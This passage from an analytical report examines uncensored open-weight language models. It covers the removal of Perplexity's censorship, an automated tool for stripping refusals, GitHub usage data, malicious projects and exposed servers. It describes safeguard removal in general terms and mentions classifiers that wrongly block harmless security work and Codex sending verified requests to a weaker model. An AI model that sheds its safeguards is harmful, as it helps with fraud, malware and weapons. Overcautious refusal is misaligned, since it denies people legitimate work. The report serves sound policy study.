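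Removing the political censorship appears to have left most of the other safeguards in place. Rager and colleagues found that the compressed copy still refused most of the harmful topics that DeepSeek's version refused, including weapons, fraud and self-harm. It discussed a few, such as drug use and cheating at school, but so did Meta's Llama, on which both 70-billion-weight versions were based.

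That is encouraging, but the compressed copy had also kept its political censorship, so it can't show whether removing that censorship also removes refusals of harmful requests. Rager and colleagues don't give the same list of harmful topics for the uncompressed copy, in which the alteration had worked. Perplexity mainly targeted censorship related to China, so the other refusals plausibly survived. A proper test would send harmful requests to the uncompressed model before and after the alteration, with no outside filters in either case.

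Perplexity tried to remove one particular restriction, but most of the altered models in Sokhansanj's test had lost their refusals across many subjects. A developer who objects only to political censorship, or only to mistaken refusals of security work, will therefore find many models that also help with fraud and far fewer that fix only that problem.

### Do beliefs about restrictions drive demand?

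If anger about restrictions drives people to uncensored models, demand should rise after a disputed restriction. Studies so far have found little sign of this, and they suggest better explanations for much of the growth in demand.

Almost all of the sudden increase in new models in November 2025 came from a free tool, released that month, that automated most of the work of removing refusals. 10a Labs found that people made 132 originals with it in November, or 55.5 per cent of the month's total. The total was therefore about 238, and about 106 came from other methods, not far above the earlier average of 89.

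Over the next few months, the number of models altered by other methods seems to have risen as well, to very roughly 160 a month. Some of those may actually have come from the same tool, since many models carry no label showing how their makers altered them. The rest of the increase could reflect stronger demand, or just more open-weight models to alter.

Applications are closer evidence of actual use. 10a Labs found 1,643 software projects on GitHub that used, recommended or defaulted to an uncensored model. About 30 new ones appeared each month in mid-2024, and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. Growth began accelerating in mid-2025, before the new tool existed, and 10a Labs links this to Ollama, which had made such models much easier to install. Hartford's Dolphin models powered 30 per cent of the projects, mainly because Ollama's library included them and a developer could add one with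 a single command.

About 16 per cent of the projects processed documents, a task for which few people would need an uncensored model, so some developers may have picked one because it was convenient. The makers of uncensored models also seem to have used whatever base models were available. The share of new uncensored releases built on Chinese models rose from 1 per cent in early 2024 to 55 per cent by the second quarter of 2025, mostly because Alibaba's Qwen models had become so widely used.

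But even if a tool explains why people made more altered models in November than in October, it doesn't explain why they wanted them. The timing also doesn't rule out that disputes contributed to the growth. In August 2025, OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o and faults in Claude set off a wave of complaints, so someone could attribute the growth in applications to those events instead. But users now quarrel with AI companies so often that almost any rise in downloads will come soon after a dispute. 10a Labs' data also stop three months before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, so they can't show whether that model's hidden safeguard had any effect.

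Each explanation predicts a somewhat different pattern in downloads:

| Reason for wanting an uncensored model | Pattern to look for |
|---|---|
| Anger about a restriction | Altered copies gain on the unaltered originals soon after a dispute |
| Privacy or cost | Altered copies and originals rise together, for example after a data leak or a price increase |
| Fiction | Growth is concentrated in models for role-play and storytelling |
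| Research | Small numbers of downloads are spread over many different models |
| A good new model to alter | Altered copies rise after each popular release, with or without a dispute |

Hugging Face has the data to test whether disputes lead people to uncensored models. Its public pages show only a model's downloads over the past month and in total. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of open models in general, used Hugging Face's internal weekly records, which go back to June 2020 and leave out repeated downloads. Nobody seems to have used those records to study the effect of disputes.

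Such a test would have to compare downloads of altered models with downloads of their originals. Suppose that in the month after a dispute, weekly downloads of the originals rise from 1,000,000 to 1,250,000, while those of altered copies rise from 100,000 to 130,000. Altered copies would have reached 125,000 by growing at the same rate as the originals, so only the other 5,000 downloads, or 4 per cent of the expected number, could be a response to the restriction. The researchers would also need to repeat the calculation for randomly chosen weeks without a dispute, to see how often a gap of that size appears anyway.

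Even a clear rise in demand would not show whether people were reacting to a belief or to the restriction itself. A security specialist may download an uncensored model because a new classifier blocks their work, without having any theory about the company. False rumours could help separate the two explanations. In April 2026, BridgeMind wrongly announced that its tests had proved Claude was "nerfed". Nothing new was blocking anyone's work, so any extra downloads that week would be better evidence that beliefs affect demand.

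Demand for uncensored models should also depend on why developers think a model has got worse. Those who think safety training has damaged it have a reason to want an uncensored model, but those who think the company is throttling it to save money would do just as well with an ordinary open-weight model, which nobody can weaken remotely. The developers quoted in complaints about Claude before June 2026 mostly blamed cost or faults rather than safeguards, so those complaints may have done little to increase demand for uncensored models, even if they drove people away from Claude.

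### What people do with them

Most use of uncensored models can't be observed. People run them on their own computers, and the developers of the original models can't monitor what they ask (WYSU, 2026). Public projects on GitHub give only a partial view. Of the projects 10a Labs found, 37 per cent were general chatbots, 16 per cent were cybersecurity tools, and about 6 per cent were for sexual role-play or storytelling.

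Defensive security is probably the strongest practical reason for having such models. A specialist who tests a company's defences has to work with attack code, and Fable 5's classifiers have blocked harmless work of that sort. The 257 cybersecurity projects that 10a Labs found are evidence of interest in security work, but not necessarily in defensive work, because a tool that finds weaknesses for a defender will often find them for an attacker too. Some specialists could use a provider's own access scheme instead, though at least one developer whom OpenAI had verified for security work reported that Codex was still sending requests to a weaker model.

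Researchers also benefit from published weights. Rager and colleagues could compare two copies of R1 1776 because Perplexity had published the weights, and they found a problem the company had missed. This is a good argument for letting researchers inspect and alter models, but a weaker one for publishing every altered copy, since a laboratory can make its own.

10a Labs classified 411 of the 1,643 projects, or 25 per cent, as explicitly malicious, meaning they were designed for things like hacking, fraud or writing malware. The category also includes content that "specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails", which is vague enough to cover some legal pornography. An AI model made these judgements, and no human checked them. The projects averaged about seven stars (GitHub's version of "likes"), so most were probably obscure. However, criminals have little reason to leave stars,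 and one effective tool could do more damage than hundreds of abandoned ones.

Evidence of harm is mostly anecdotal. WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports that a person in a chat room supporting the Islamic State group claimed to have used an uncensored model to research explosives for an attack. It doesn't establish whether the claim was true or the answers were any good. After a demonstration for members of the US Congress in April 2026, Representative Andy Ogles spoke of software available on "kind of the black market". WYSU notes that Hugging Face and GitHub, where people get these models, are not black markets. The models' easy availability there is arguably more worrying than a black market would be.

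SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with the internet-scanning company Censys, found 175,000 publicly reachable machines around the world running open models outside the large companies' systems. Nearly half were set up to let the model use tools, for instance to run code. Most of these models may have had their original refusals intact, but no provider monitors them for misuse or can close an attacker's account.

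Uncensored models are also much harder to remove than jailbreaks are to block. A company can fix the flaw that a jailbreak exploits, as happened with many of the methods in the 2022 interviews. When one of the three largest distributors of compressed copies disappeared from Hugging Face, other copies of the same models remained elsewhere. If a dispute over a badly designed filter leads more people to publish altered models, those models will still be available after the company apologises and fixes the filter.

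When developers build uncensored models into products, other people may use the models without having chosen to. 10a Labs found 110 projects that mentioned the messaging service Telegram, where developers had turned uncensored models into bots that anyone could talk to. Hartford's argument about controlling one's own computer does not apply to those users, and Hartford accepted in 2023 that public chatbots should refuse dangerous questions.
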